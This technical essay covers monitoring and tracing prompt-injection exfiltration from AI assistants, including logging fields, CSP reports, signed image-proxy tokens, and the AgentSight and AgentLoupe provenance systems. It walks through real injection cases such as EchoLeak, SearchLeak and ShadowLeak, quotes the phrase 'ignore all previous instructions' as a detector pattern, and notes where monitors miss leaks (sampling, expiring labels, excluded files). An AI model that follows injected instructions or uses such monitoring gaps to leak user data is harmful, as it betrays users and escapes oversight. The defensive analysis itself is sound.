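OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a safeguard that looks for requests that would pass something from the user's conversation to an outside party. When it finds one, it either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies Safe Url to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations.

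Detecting such a transfer requires information from two layers. The conversation is available at the generation layer, while the request goes out at the rendering layer or through a tool. Safe Url in effect tests for condition 3, that the request depends on private data.

The index lets this test run with little computation, because the software doesn't have to compare the address with the conversation. It treats every address outside the index as one that might depend on private data. This causes false alarms, as with the newsletter's images, but it also blocks addresses that contain encoded private data, which a search for matching text could miss.

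Safe Url doesn't test condition 4. The user learns what would be sent and can refuse, but OpenAI doesn't describe any step that links the request to the email that caused it.

### Whether strict blocking makes a detector unnecessary

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a much stricter optional setting that turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and may prevent it from displaying images in regular answers. The setting also limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network, as *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains.

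Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes the setting. He argues that the only way to solve the lethal trifecta is to remove one of its three parts, and that the ability to send out data is by far the easiest to restrict while keeping the assistant useful. He also likes that the rules don't depend on another AI system, which an attacker might fool.

The post on trackr.live gives another reason to restrict where an assistant can send data. An operator can list the few destinations the assistant needs, but can't anticipate the endless ways an attacker might word an injection. OpenAI also reports that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble the tricks con artists play on people. One such attack, an email reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked in half of the tests.

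If a strict exit control is this good, a detector might seem superfluous. The argument for that conclusion needs four premises:

1. Every leak needs an outgoing request.
2. Fixed rules cover every route by which a request can leave.
3. No permitted request can carry private data to a stranger.
4. The product is still worth using under those rules.

If the first three premises hold, nothing can leak and a detector has nothing to find. The fourth matters because people will switch off rules that make the product useless. The first premise is safe because it follows from how these leaks work, but the other three are open to doubt.

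The second is hard to establish, because an operator can't easily show that no route remains. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in workplaces where administrators manage the accounts, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps. OpenAI warns that data could still get out through those apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or techniques nobody has discovered yet. ReLeak bypassed Microsoft's rule against outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox.

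EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Superhuman case all contradict the third premise, because each used a host that the operator had approved. The Silent Egress result for permitted domains doesn't weaken this evidence, because the attacker's domain was never on the list. An operator could make the premise hold by permitting only hosts that neither forward requests nor store anything a stranger can read, but few products could work with such a short list. Connected apps pose the same problem, and OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything in Lockdown Mode unless the administrator can confirm that outsiders won't see the result.

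As for the fourth, many people use an assistant because it can browse the open web. OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode, and those who have it on can turn it off for a single chat. Most conversations presumably run on ChatGPT's default settings, and Willison infers from Lockdown Mode's existence that these defaults don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

A middle course is to let the user approve each risky request. Microsoft gives the example of Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. This keeps the feature available but interrupts the user. The protection also depends on the user reading what is on the screen, which no fixed rule can guarantee.

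An assistant that summarizes internal documents as plain text, with no tools, images or links, has almost no ways for data to leave. Its operator would do better to keep those features out than to build a detector.

Even when blocking stops a leak, it doesn't identify the document that carried the attack or the person it targeted. Suppose a CSP blocks an image request that contains the contract price. The browser's violation report includes the page's address, the blocked address and the directive that blocked it, but it has no field for the stranger's email. That email may still be in forty other mailboxes, and it can still distort the summary the employee reads. Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent that distortion either.

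A log of blocked requests is itself a useful detector, because a request to an unlisted host is a far more specific sign of trouble than a classifier's flag on an email. But to find the email behind a blocked request, an investigator still has to match the request to the answer that caused it, and that answer to the documents in its context.

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends combining fixed rules with classifiers and continuous monitoring. It says this adds complexity, delay and false alarms, but gives no figures for how much protection monitoring adds once outbound channels are restricted. That probably depends on how much traffic the rules still allow. A monitor has the most to check where the assistant can reach shared hosts, write through connected apps, or open unlisted addresses with the user's approval.

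## What to record at ingestion, generation and rendering

An investigator can trace a request, whether or not it was blocked, to the email that caused it only if someone kept the right records. To test the four conditions for a leak, the investigator needs the documents as the model received them, the answer as the model wrote it, the requests that were actually sent, and enough detail to run the model again.

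| Layer | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Origin of the user's request: typed, or filled in by a link | To check that the user wrote it |
| Ingestion | Document identifier and the exact text the model received | To remove the document and run the model again |
| Ingestion | Sender, and whether the mail server could verify the address | To find other messages from the same source |
| Ingestion | Trust level, based on who could have written the text | To test condition 1, outside content in the context |
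| Ingestion | Sensitivity label and access rights | To test condition 2, private data in the context |
| Ingestion | Text that a human reader can't see | To spot hidden instructions |
| Generation | Model version, settings and operator's instructions | To repeat the run under the same conditions |
| Generation | Raw answer, before any cleaning, with times | To find addresses that later steps remove |
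| Generation | Tool calls, with their arguments and results | To find data that left, or outside text that came in, through a tool |
| Generation | Every address in the answer and the tool calls, after parsing | To test condition 3, a request that depends on private data |
| Rendering | Answer as displayed | To establish what the user could have noticed |
| Rendering | Full address, time and outcome of every request | To confirm that data left |
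| Rendering | Machine that made the request | To find out who else has a log of it |
| Rendering | Any click by the user | To tell a zero-click leak from one that needed a click |

The trust level needs the most thought, because a document's storage location is a poor guide to it. A colleague's email can quote a stranger, and outsiders may be able to edit an internal file. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a security firm's account of an attack on ChatGPT, lists other places where an attacker can leave text for an assistant, including calendar invitations, customer records, chat messages and file metadata. The ingestion log therefore has to cover every connector and should give each document the trust level of its least trusted part.

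Recording the exact text matters because an identifier only points to a document, and the document can change. If the attacker makes a web page harmless after the leak, an investigator who fetches it again won't see the original text, and rerunning the model on the new version won't show whether the original caused the leak.

The software that extracts addresses should use the same parser as the display, to avoid the gap that EchoLeak exploited. The rendering log should also record the full address of each request. A company's network equipment usually can't record it, because encryption hides everything after the host name unless the company decrypts its employees' traffic. The contract price in the running example would be in the hidden part.

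### The log of a harmless answer

Here is an invented log for an ordinary morning summary, with some fields left out for space.

| Time | Layer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00.0 | Ingestion | Employee types "Summarize today's unread email" |
| 9:00:00.3 | Ingestion | Email 1: colleague, inside, confidential, no hidden text |
| 9:00:00.3 | Ingestion | Email 2: newsletter, outside, not confidential, one hidden line |
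| 9:00:00.3 | Ingestion | Email 3: unknown sender, outside, not confidential, no hidden text |
| 9:00:01.1 | Generation | Answer begins |
| 9:00:02.4 | Generation | Image address: `news.example/logo.png` |
| 9:00:02.5 | Rendering | Employee's browser requests `news.example/logo.png`, no click |
| 9:00:03.8 | Generation | Answer ends, no tool calls |
| 9:00:03.9 | Rendering | Summary and one image on screen |

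The signs that might worry an analyst here probably have ordinary explanations. The context held both outside content and a confidential email, but the image address almost certainly doesn't depend on the contract price, because the newsletter contains exactly the same address. One message had hidden text, which is common in marketing emails, whose senders use it to set the preview in the recipient's inbox. The browser contacted an outside host before the answer was finished, which is normal because it displays the answer as it arrives.

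### What OpenTelemetry covers

Operators can take part of the record format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common format for software to report its operations. Each operation becomes a span, a record with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the attributes for model calls, retrievals, tool calls and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text, often for use in search).

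These conventions cover the generation layer fairly well, with attributes for the model's name, its settings, the messages it received, its answer, and the arguments and results of tool calls. One setting is the seed, a number that controls the random choices in an answer. Reusing the seed makes the same answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a single repeat run can mislead.

However, the software should leave out all the text, including messages, answers, tool arguments and retrieved documents, unless the operator opts in to recording it. Greptime (2026), a database company, gives an example in which one line of code starts recording calls to OpenAI's models, with a comment that prompts and answers need to be switched on separately. A team that adds only that line will know how many tokens were in a leaking answer but won't be able to see the address in it.

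The OpenTelemetry conventions cover little of the ingestion layer. They require only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, and the retrieval span has no attribute for the document's sender, trust level, sensitivity or hidden text. The conventions also have no attributes for what the browser displayed or fetched. OpenTelemetry's ordinary spans for web requests can record what the operator's own servers send, but the operator has to connect those spans to the answer. The page's section on "Streaming chunks", the pieces in which an answer arrives, contains only the word "TODO".

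Operators can fill some of these gaps with a hook, which is their own code that runs on each model call and can add attributes to the span. Many tracing systems sample, keeping only a fraction of their records to save space, and a system that keeps 1% will miss a single leak 99 times out of 100. OpenTelemetry recommends running the hook whether or not the system keeps the span, so a monitor can still get the text. Operators should also check for truncation, which the conventions allow, because it could cut off an address near the end of a long answer.

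The attribute names may still change. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to their own repository (*Moved*). They still had "Development" status there on August 21, 2026, with no official release, according to TrueFoundry (2026), which sells software for running AI systems. An operator who adopts them should record which version each log uses.

### Finding text that people can't see

Hidden text takes more work to record than any other field missing from the conventions. An author can hide text by making it white on a white page, making it too small to read, placing it off the page or behind a picture, or using a font that draws every letter as a blank. Writing a separate rule for each method would always leave new methods undetected.

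Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, avoids this by comparing the text in a file with the text visible on the page. The tool works on PDFs and web pages in four steps:

1. It extracts the text in blocks, each with its position on the page.
2. It compares each block with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as "ignore all previous instructions", and marks passages with a similar meaning.
3. For each block with a marked passage, it makes an image of that small area of the page and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image.
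4. It reports any marked words that the OCR did not find.

The comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid the text. It also avoids flagging documents that discuss prompts openly. Murray's paper, for example, visibly quotes many malicious prompts, and a detector that read only its text would probably flag it.

| Test documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 26 that Murray made, covering nine ways of hiding text | Found the hidden prompt in all 26 |
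| 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and academic preprints | Found the hidden prompt in all 113 |
| 6 real documents with visible prompts | Flagged none |
| 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | Flagged 3, all false alarms caused by OCR errors |

The false-positive rate on the conference papers is only 0.092%. The perfect score on the 113 real documents is less impressive, because Murray started with 17 preprints from an earlier study and found the rest by searching the web for phrases like those on the tool's list. The score is therefore little evidence that the tool can detect hidden instructions worded differently. None of the ten phrases on the list concerns sending data anywhere, so an email like the one in EchoLeak would probably pass step 2 unflagged and never reach the OCR.

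The result for the conference papers is similarly uncertain. Murray chose these papers because the organizers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The writers may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them. Murray doesn't discuss which happened, and calculates the reported rate as if the unflagged papers had no hidden prompts.

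It makes sense for a monitor to drop the list of phrases and record all text missing from the image. This would cover instructions in any wording, but the 0.092% rate would no longer apply. Newsletter preview lines and OCR errors would turn up constantly, so this field would make a poor alarm, though it would still be useful to check once a request looks suspicious.

The check is slow enough to limit where it can run. On a 2021 laptop, the tool averaged 68.25 seconds per conference paper, or about 62 hours for the whole set. It averaged 43.75 seconds each on the 119 real documents, many of them CVs of one or two pages. At that speed, checking 20 unread emails would take nearly 15 minutes, and running OCR on every block would take longer still. The mail system should therefore run the check when a message arrives and store the result.

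Comparing text with its image also can't find instructions in plain view. Reports from August 2026 describe instructions that are unreadable when scanned and that the model decodes later.

### Image loads that produce no CSP report

At the rendering layer, a browser can report requests that violate the page's CSP. Under W3C's specification, it reports only these violations, so the reports are not a complete log of outgoing requests. The EchoLeak request went to a permitted Microsoft host, so it would have produced no report.

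Adding a report-only policy alongside the enforced one can fill much of this gap, because the browser checks every request against both. If the report-only policy is `img-src 'none'`, every image that the page requests over the network violates it, including the page's own icons. The browser reports each violation to the operator, but the report-only policy doesn't block the image. Report-only mode is meant for trials, but W3C's rules also allow permanent use.

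Each report has a field for whether the policy was enforced or report-only, which an analyst needs to tell a blocked request from one that may have gone ahead. Even a blocked request can still have sent data out if a redirect was involved. If a permitted host redirects the browser to a forbidden one, the browser blocks the second step, but the permitted host has already received everything in the address the page first requested. The browser reports that first address as blocked and leaves out where the redirect led, because the page should not have access to that information.

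The reports also don't cover ordinary clicks on links, or requests that another server makes on the browser's behalf. The operator's page can log clicks itself. When a host forwards requests, the best available evidence is the full address the browser sent to that host.

### Images that load before the answer is clean

In the SearchLeak attack that Varonis demonstrated, Copilot cleaned the answer only after the browser had requested the image. This order of events would have been hard to recover from most logs. The finished page displayed no image, and the enforced Content Security Policy (CSP) produced no report because the request went to Bing, which the policy permitted.

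The ingestion log would also have shown nothing suspicious, because the instruction came from a link rather than a document. The attacker sent the employee a link to Microsoft's own site with a search query already filled in, and Copilot followed the query as an instruction when the employee clicked. A log that labels every query as the user's words would have attributed the attacker's text to the employee. The log should therefore record whether the user typed a request or a link supplied it. A request from a link counts as outside content, so condition 1 holds even if the assistant retrieved no outside document.

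To detect the image itself, the log must show when each piece of the answer reached the browser, when each request was made and when the cleaning step ran. Early loading is normal, as the harmless log shows, but in SearchLeak the browser had already loaded an image that the software then removed as unsafe. Any such case is worth investigating, whatever the image's address contains.

Customers had little help checking whether this had happened to them. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on June 4, rates the flaw critical and lists it as not exploited. Microsoft had already fixed it and told customers they didn't need to act. The notice doesn't list signs to look for in a log or explain how the image loaded, so the timing is known only from Varonis. Varonis recommends looking for Copilot search links whose queries contain HTML tags or instructions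 to put data in image addresses. An employer that logs full addresses in its employees' browsers could run that search on old records.

### Requests from machines outside the operator's control

Link previews in messaging apps make it harder to know which machine to watch. Depending on the app, the request for a preview comes from the sender's device, the recipient's device or the app company's servers. If it comes from the company's servers, neither the assistant's operator nor the recipient's employer will have a record of it.

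The operator can still log every message the assistant posts, the addresses in it, and whether it included a request to turn off previews. To find out how a particular app handles links, the operator can post a link to its own server and check the server's log to see which machine, if any, requests the address. Until the operator has tested the app, it is safest to assume that it fetches every link the assistant posts.

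The ShadowLeak attack sent data out without passing it through the customer's devices. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research when connected to a user's Gmail. In Radware's demonstration, the user asked for research on the day's emails. The agent read a personnel email with an employee's name and address, and also an email from the attacker. It then used its browsing tool to open a URL that contained the employee's details. The browsing tool ran on OpenAI's servers, and nothing appeared on the user's screen.

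Radware points out that the customer's web gateway, device monitoring and browser policies could not observe this request, because it never crossed the customer's network. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes two of the researchers calling such threats "nearly impossible to detect" for the business customer. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its point about where the request came from still holds. The customer's mail logs could have shown at most that the attacker's email arrived and that the assistant had access to the mailbox.

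OpenAI was able to record the tool call, but the request alone would not have been easy to interpret there either. The model encoded the employee's details before it passed the address to the browsing tool, so the tool received a string with no readable name in it. To recognize the leak, an analyst at OpenAI would have needed to compare the tool call with the emails in the context.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the firm had not seen anyone exploit it. Radware recommends continuously comparing an agent's actions with the user's original goal. On a hosted assistant, only the provider can do this unless it gives customers the tool calls with their full arguments. A company should ask whether the provider does so before connecting its mailboxes.

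### Who can see which layer

| Party | Ingestion | Generation | Outgoing requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that runs its own assistant | Everything the assistant retrieves | Raw answers and tool calls | Requests from its servers, and browser requests if its page reports them |
| Provider of a hosted assistant | Everything its connectors fetch | Raw answers and tool calls | Requests from its servers, and browser requests if its page reports them |
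| Employer that uses a hosted assistant | Its own mail and file logs, plus whatever the provider shares | Only what the provider shares | Requests from employees' devices |
| Messaging app company | None of the assistant's sources | The posted answer | Previews that its servers fetch |
| User | Their own mail and files | The displayed answer | Usually none, apart from their own clicks |

The employer stands to lose the most from exfiltration but sees the least of the pipeline. A provider can join records from all three layers for requests that its own servers and pages make, but it may not know which of a customer's documents are confidential or which senders the customer trusts. A full record on a hosted assistant therefore usually requires the provider to share its generation log or the customer to share its labels for documents and senders.

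### Private data in the logs

A log that can prove a leak also contains the leaked data, because it records the text of the emails, the answer, and the address with the contract price in it. CSP reports contain the price too. Before sending a report, the browser removes any username, password or fragment (the part after a # sign) from the address, but it keeps the path and parameters. If an outside company collects the reports, the operator has sent the price to another third party.

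The log also gathers text from many mailboxes in one place. An engineer who can search it could read salary discussions that file permissions would have kept them from opening, and an intruder would find it more useful than any single mailbox. The log also contains the stranger's instructions, so if an analyst asks another language model to summarize it, that model will read them and could follow them.

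OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data keep the text in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the span. The store can then have stricter access rules than the operational logs. Engineers can use the spans to fix a slow response, and only the few people who investigate leaks can open the text.

An operator can avoid storing the text by recording only its hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and the same data always produces the same code. But a plain hash protects a short value badly. A price of up to seven digits has only ten million possibilities, and a computer can hash all of them in seconds to find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. With or without a key, nobody can run the model again from hashes alone, so an operator who stores only hashes cannot test condition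 4, whether the request would have gone out without the outside content.

A better compromise is to vary how long the operator keeps the text. Every leak needs an outgoing request, so the operator can soon delete the text used to produce answers that contained no addresses and involved no tool calls, and keep the rest for longer. This also erases evidence of some failed attacks, including attempts that would have warned of a later successful one.

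## Linking the records of one answer into a chain

The records of one morning summary come from at least three machines: the server that fetches the mail, the server that runs the model, and the employee's computer. Many employees may ask for the same kind of summary at nine o'clock, so the monitor can't tell from timestamps alone which image request belongs to which answer. It needs an identifier that appears in every record of one answer.

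### One identifier from the mailbox to the screen

Engineers have the same problem when a slow web page depends on dozens of services, and they solve it with distributed tracing. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a standard header, `traceparent`, that one program attaches to its request to another. The header contains a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal characters, which stays the same for the whole operation, and a parent ID of 16, which identifies the step that sent the request. Each service that receives the header replaces the parent ID with the ID of its own step before passing the header on with its own requests. If a service receives no header, it creates a new trace ID.

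Here is how the records of the morning summary might look, with the IDs shortened.

| Record | Trace ID | Own ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant receives the employee's request | 4bf9 | 01 | None |
| Mail software fetches three emails | 4bf9 | 02 | 01 |
| Model writes the answer | 4bf9 | 03 | 01 |
| Browser requests the newsletter's logo | None | None | None |

Tracing software can also copy the IDs into ordinary log lines, as OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains, so an analyst can search the mail server's log for the same trace ID. Tools on other machines can join the trace too. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to tools, has a convention for passing `traceparent` in a metadata field.

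A trace covers one operation, but an injection can last longer. If the employee asks a follow-up question, the assistant starts a new trace, but the stranger's email from the first trace is still in the context. The record of each model call should list every document in the context, including those the assistant fetched during an earlier trace. The email's identifier then links the two traces.

### Where the identifier disappears

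The last row of the table has no IDs because browsers don't add the header when they load an image. The W3C group that maintains the format isn't developing a standard for this, since its *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025), which runs until August 2027, puts browsers' built-in handling of trace headers out of scope.

OpenTelemetry's *Browser* describes a partial remedy: the server writes its trace ID into the page, and a script reports the browser's activity under that ID. The guide describes browser support as experimental and mostly unspecified. Its add-ons record page loads, requests made by scripts, and user actions. An image in a streamed answer fits none of these, because the browser requests it without a script and after the page has loaded. A chat page may also stay open all day, and every answer the employee receives would then share the same ID unless the server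 sent a new one with each answer.

A script can add the header to its own requests, but W3C warns that a request to another site may fail if that site doesn't accept the header.

Third-party services cause a different gap because, even if the header reaches an outside host, the resulting record is in someone else's log. OpenTelemetry suggests withholding trace IDs from outside services, because they can reveal how a company's systems fit together. It also suggests ignoring or cleaning IDs from untrusted sources. An attacker can forge trace IDs that collide with real ones, and W3C warns that this can make monitoring data unusable. In a leak monitor, a forged ID could also attach the attacker's request to an innocent employee's answer.

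The safe course is to start a new trace at the boundary and keep a private record that pairs the new ID with the old one. Without that record, the restart breaks the chain. W3C lists restarts and IDs lost inside one part of a system as reasons traces are "often broken".

### A signed token for each answer

An image proxy can restore the link to the browser. The operator writes the addresses that the browser requests and owns the server that receives the requests, so the identifier can go in the address instead of a header.

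*go-camo*, an open-source version of the Camo proxy that GitHub uses, provides most of what is needed. The web application signs each image URL with an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key, and replaces it with a proxy URL that contains the signature and the original URL.

This signature covers only the address. If forty summaries include the newsletter's logo, all forty contain the same signed address, and the proxy's log won't show which answer caused which request. An operator can fix this by signing more than the address:

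*t* = HMAC(*K*, *a* ‖ *u* ‖ *e*)

Here *t* is the token, *K* the secret key, *a* an identifier for the answer, *u* the image's full address, and *e* an expiry time. The sign ‖ means that the software joins the fields with clear boundaries, so that nobody can move characters from one field to the next. *go-camo* doesn't do this, so an operator would have to add it. The steps would be:

1. As the model writes, the display software finds each image address before that piece of the answer reaches the browser.
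2. It computes the token and replaces the address with one on the proxy that contains *a*, *u*, *e* and *t*.
3. The browser requests the new address.
4. The proxy recomputes the token, and refuses the request if the result differs or the token has expired.
5. The proxy logs *a* next to *u*, and then contacts the outside host without sending it *a*.

The last row of the earlier table would now have an answer ID, which the operator could match to trace 4bf9. The proxy can also log where redirects lead, which a browser's CSP report leaves out. *go-camo* follows up to three redirects by default.

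The page's CSP must allow images only from the proxy, or the browser could load them directly from other sites. Operators should also be careful with *go-camo*'s sample code, which leaves addresses that begin with `https` unchanged because developers built Camo to prevent browser warnings about unencrypted images on encrypted pages. Most images on the web now have `https` addresses, so a monitor based on that code would miss nearly all images. GitLab's *Proxying assets* describes a broader setup that sends any image, video or audio file from an outside source through the proxy.

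The token links a request to an answer but doesn't make the request safe. The software signs whatever address the model writes, so even an address containing the contract price gets a valid token. The operator benefits because the request arrives at its own server, with the answer's ID attached, before anything has gone to the stranger.

A token can also turn up in the wrong answer, as the attacker's signed addresses did in CamoLeak. Adding *a* to the token alone doesn't prevent this, because a token copied from the attacker's own answer would still be valid until it expired, and the proxy would log the request under the attacker's answer. The display software therefore has to sign every image address again, including those that already point to the proxy. The log would then record, under the victim's answer, a request for an image from the operator's own proxy, which should almost never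 happen for an innocent reason.

Using a different address for each answer slows loading. *go-camo* recommends putting a content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of popular files, in front of the proxy. The network can't reuse those copies across answers unless the operator configures it to ignore the token in the address, and then some requests will never reach the proxy's log.

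Microsoft's widely used Safe Links service already connects click records to emails in a similar way. It checks links when employees click on them and records the full address, any redirects and the ID of the email that contained the link, so an analyst can go straight from the click to the message. Microsoft notes that this fails for links in the Drafts and Sent folders, where the email's ID is missing or set to a default value.

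Lim (2025), in *M365 Copilot Chat Safe Link Monitoring*, shares a search that links records that have no common ID. It collects the sites Copilot consulted in the past hour and looks for blocked clicks on matching addresses in the same hour. It doesn't check which event came first or compare users, so one employee's click can match another employee's Copilot session.

### AgentSight and the machine the agent runs on

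Headers and proxy tokens don't cover every command that an agent runs on its own machine. A coding agent can start a shell, which can start a download program, and ordinary programs like these don't pass on a trace ID. Two research systems look for the missing links by monitoring the machine from outside the agent's code.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF, a technology that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One eBPF program attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's traffic with the model, before encryption on the way out and after decryption on the way in. Another records kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection. AgentSight then links the two streams in three ways:

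- **Process ancestry.** The operating system records which program started which, so AgentSight can trace a download program back to the agent.
- **Time.** AgentSight links a model response to events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after it.
- **Matching arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the kernel event.

Zheng and colleagues write that these signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong. Ancestry is a recorded fact, but it ties an event to an agent, not to a particular response. The other two signals require inferring a link from coincidence, though an exact match on a long and unusual address is good evidence.

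In a prompt-injection test of AgentSight, an agent was told to download and build a C program. The project's documentation led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, from loading the page to sending the data, in 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model read the merged record and gave it a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task.

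The merging is useful because a person can read 37 events in a few minutes. But Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the links were correct, or how the second model scored harmless builds, which also download files and contact outside servers. The second model could also follow the hidden prompt if the record includes it.

AgentSight's abstract reports an overhead of less than 3%. Monitoring lengthened the three tasks by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, so the average of 2.9% is within that limit but two of the tasks exceed it. Each figure is based on three runs with AgentSight and three without.

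### Five candidate causes in half a second

Linking by time works well enough when one agent is working alone. If its model responds once every ten seconds, a window of 500 milliseconds will rarely contain a second response. A busy server is different. When responses arrive at a rate of λ per second, a window of *w* seconds contains λ*w* of them on average. At 10 responses a second and 500 milliseconds, that is

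10 × 0.5 = 5.

An outgoing request then has about five candidate causes. Shortening the window to 100 milliseconds reduces the average to one, but any program that starts 200 milliseconds after its response falls outside the window.

The other two signals can narrow the choice. Process ancestry is enough if each employee's agent runs as a separate process, but it doesn't help if one process serves everyone. Matching arguments would work for an address containing a contract price that appears in only one of the five answers, but not for the newsletter's logo if all five included it. A shared trace ID avoids the guesswork, so operators should use one wherever the software can pass it on.

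Counting steps has much the same weakness as measuring time. In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) studied agent logs from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. They measured the distance between an injection and a sensitive action, such as sending an email, in 454 pairs, each from a single run. The median distance was 23 steps in order of execution. When they added links that the log recorded, such as between saving a note and reading it back, the median shortest path fell to 12.

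In their example, an agent saves an instruction in a note at step 6 and reads it back at step 24, just before it acts. A monitor that checks only the last few steps would find the note but not the source of its text.

Some of this shortening was inevitable, because adding links to a graph cannot make the shortest path longer. Much of it came from linking each tool call to its own result, which are arguably one event. Without those links, the median reduction fell from 9 steps to 3, although 91.0% of the pairs still had a shorter path. In a set of banking tasks, where runs were shorter and agents had no notes to save, only 33.8% of pairs did.

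A recorded path also isn't proof of a cause. For the two OpenAI models, which had enough successful attacks to test this, the size of the reduction did not reliably predict whether an attack worked. Hossain and Haldar also tried a rule that blocks a sensitive action if the path from untrusted content is at most two or three links long. It blocked five attacks that the same rule missed when it counted steps in order, and it blocked no additional harmless actions. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because five cases could not have reached the usual 5% threshold in the exact test they used. Even when all five differences point the same way, the *p*-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

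They therefore call the paths candidates for influence, and a leak monitor should treat them the same way. The chain shows which emails could have affected a request, so an investigator knows which ones to remove before running the model again.

### Labels that stay on files

An agent can also cause a connection long after it has finished. For example, it could write a script that opens the connection and schedule the script to run an hour later. The operating system's scheduler would start the script, so the script wouldn't be a descendant of the agent. AgentSight's filter keeps only events from the agent and its descendants, so it would discard the connection before the linking began. Even without the filter, the connection would come far too late for a half-second window.

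Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with this by attaching the link to the things the agent touches. Their system captures model traffic and kernel events much as AgentSight does. When it detects a new prompt to the model, it gives the program that sent it a numbered label, which then spreads by fixed rules:

1. A program passes its label to any program it starts.
2. A program that writes a file puts its label on the file.
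3. A program that opens or runs a labeled file takes on the file's label.
4. A network connection takes the label of the program that sends data through it, and passes the label to a program that receives data from it.

The label doesn't depend on the words in a file or request, so encoding the data doesn't remove it. For the same reason, the label can't show that a request contains or depends on private data. Showing that requires a separate test.

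Bao and colleagues demonstrated two cases. In the first, the scheduled script, AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five exchanges with the model and linked the script's eventual network connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In the second, one session wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. A later, independent session opened the file and ran an unwanted command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries, again over five exchanges, and linked the two sessions through the file.

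The second case resembles an injection that lies dormant in a mailbox, and a monitor limited to one session would have found only the later half of the case. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight could not have made either link. Their claim follows from AgentSight's design, but they list a direct comparison on such cases as future work.

They did compare the two systems' speed, averaging five runs of each task. The table shows how much longer each task took with monitoring than without it.

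| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Monitoring can't have made the computer faster, so the negative figure suggests that differences of about a percentage point are probably noise. The slowdown from spreading labels is clearer, at least for compiling. In Bao and colleagues' timings, labels added almost eight percentage points to compiling, more than to any other task, although they write that compiling minimizes this slowdown. Compiling involves many file operations and few waits for the model, so waiting does little to mask the extra work. An assistant that mostly waits for a model would probably slow down less.

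AgentLoupe keeps its labels in tables in the kernel's memory, and Bao and colleagues don't discuss what happens to them when the machine restarts. An operator should test this, because a scheduled job can easily outlast a restart.

### When everything seems connected

Labels that persist on files can spread too far, a problem researchers call dependency explosion. If three programs open each labeled file and each program writes two new files, one labeled file leads to 6 new ones in the first round, 36 in the second and 7,776 in the fifth.

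Links could spread quickly in an office. If an assistant saves its morning summary in a shared team file, and every colleague's assistant reads that file before writing its own summary, then within days most of the team's documents have a link to the stranger's email. The links correctly show where information could have flowed, but they no longer help an investigator find a cause. Removing every linked document before rerunning the model would remove most of the context.

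AgentLoupe limits how far labels spread by starting a new one with each independent prompt. If the program already had a label, AgentLoupe logs a pointer from the new label to the old one. An analyst can follow the pointer, but the software doesn't merge the two chains. It also doesn't let an older label replace a newer one, or a label from one session take over another, and it logs the transfers it refuses. Users can exclude noisy files and set labels to expire.

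If labels expire, an attacker can break the chain by waiting until they do. The time window has the same weakness on a shorter scale. Excluding files is also risky if an attacker can write to an excluded file. For a mail assistant, it seems better to keep old links and rank them by age and number of steps, so that an analyst starts with the most direct path and can still reach the others.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels spread where they shouldn't or fail to follow a real connection, and they call for experiments in which the true chain is known in advance. There may be no ready-made test for this. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, and none of the benchmarks they cataloged evaluates a complete provenance chain. They chose the works by following citations,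 so they may have missed such a benchmark.

An operator can use its own traffic to get a first estimate of how often the labels or the time window link records correctly. When a request has a trace ID, the correct link is already known, so the operator can check whether either method would have produced it. This covers only requests for which tracing works, and those are probably easier to link.

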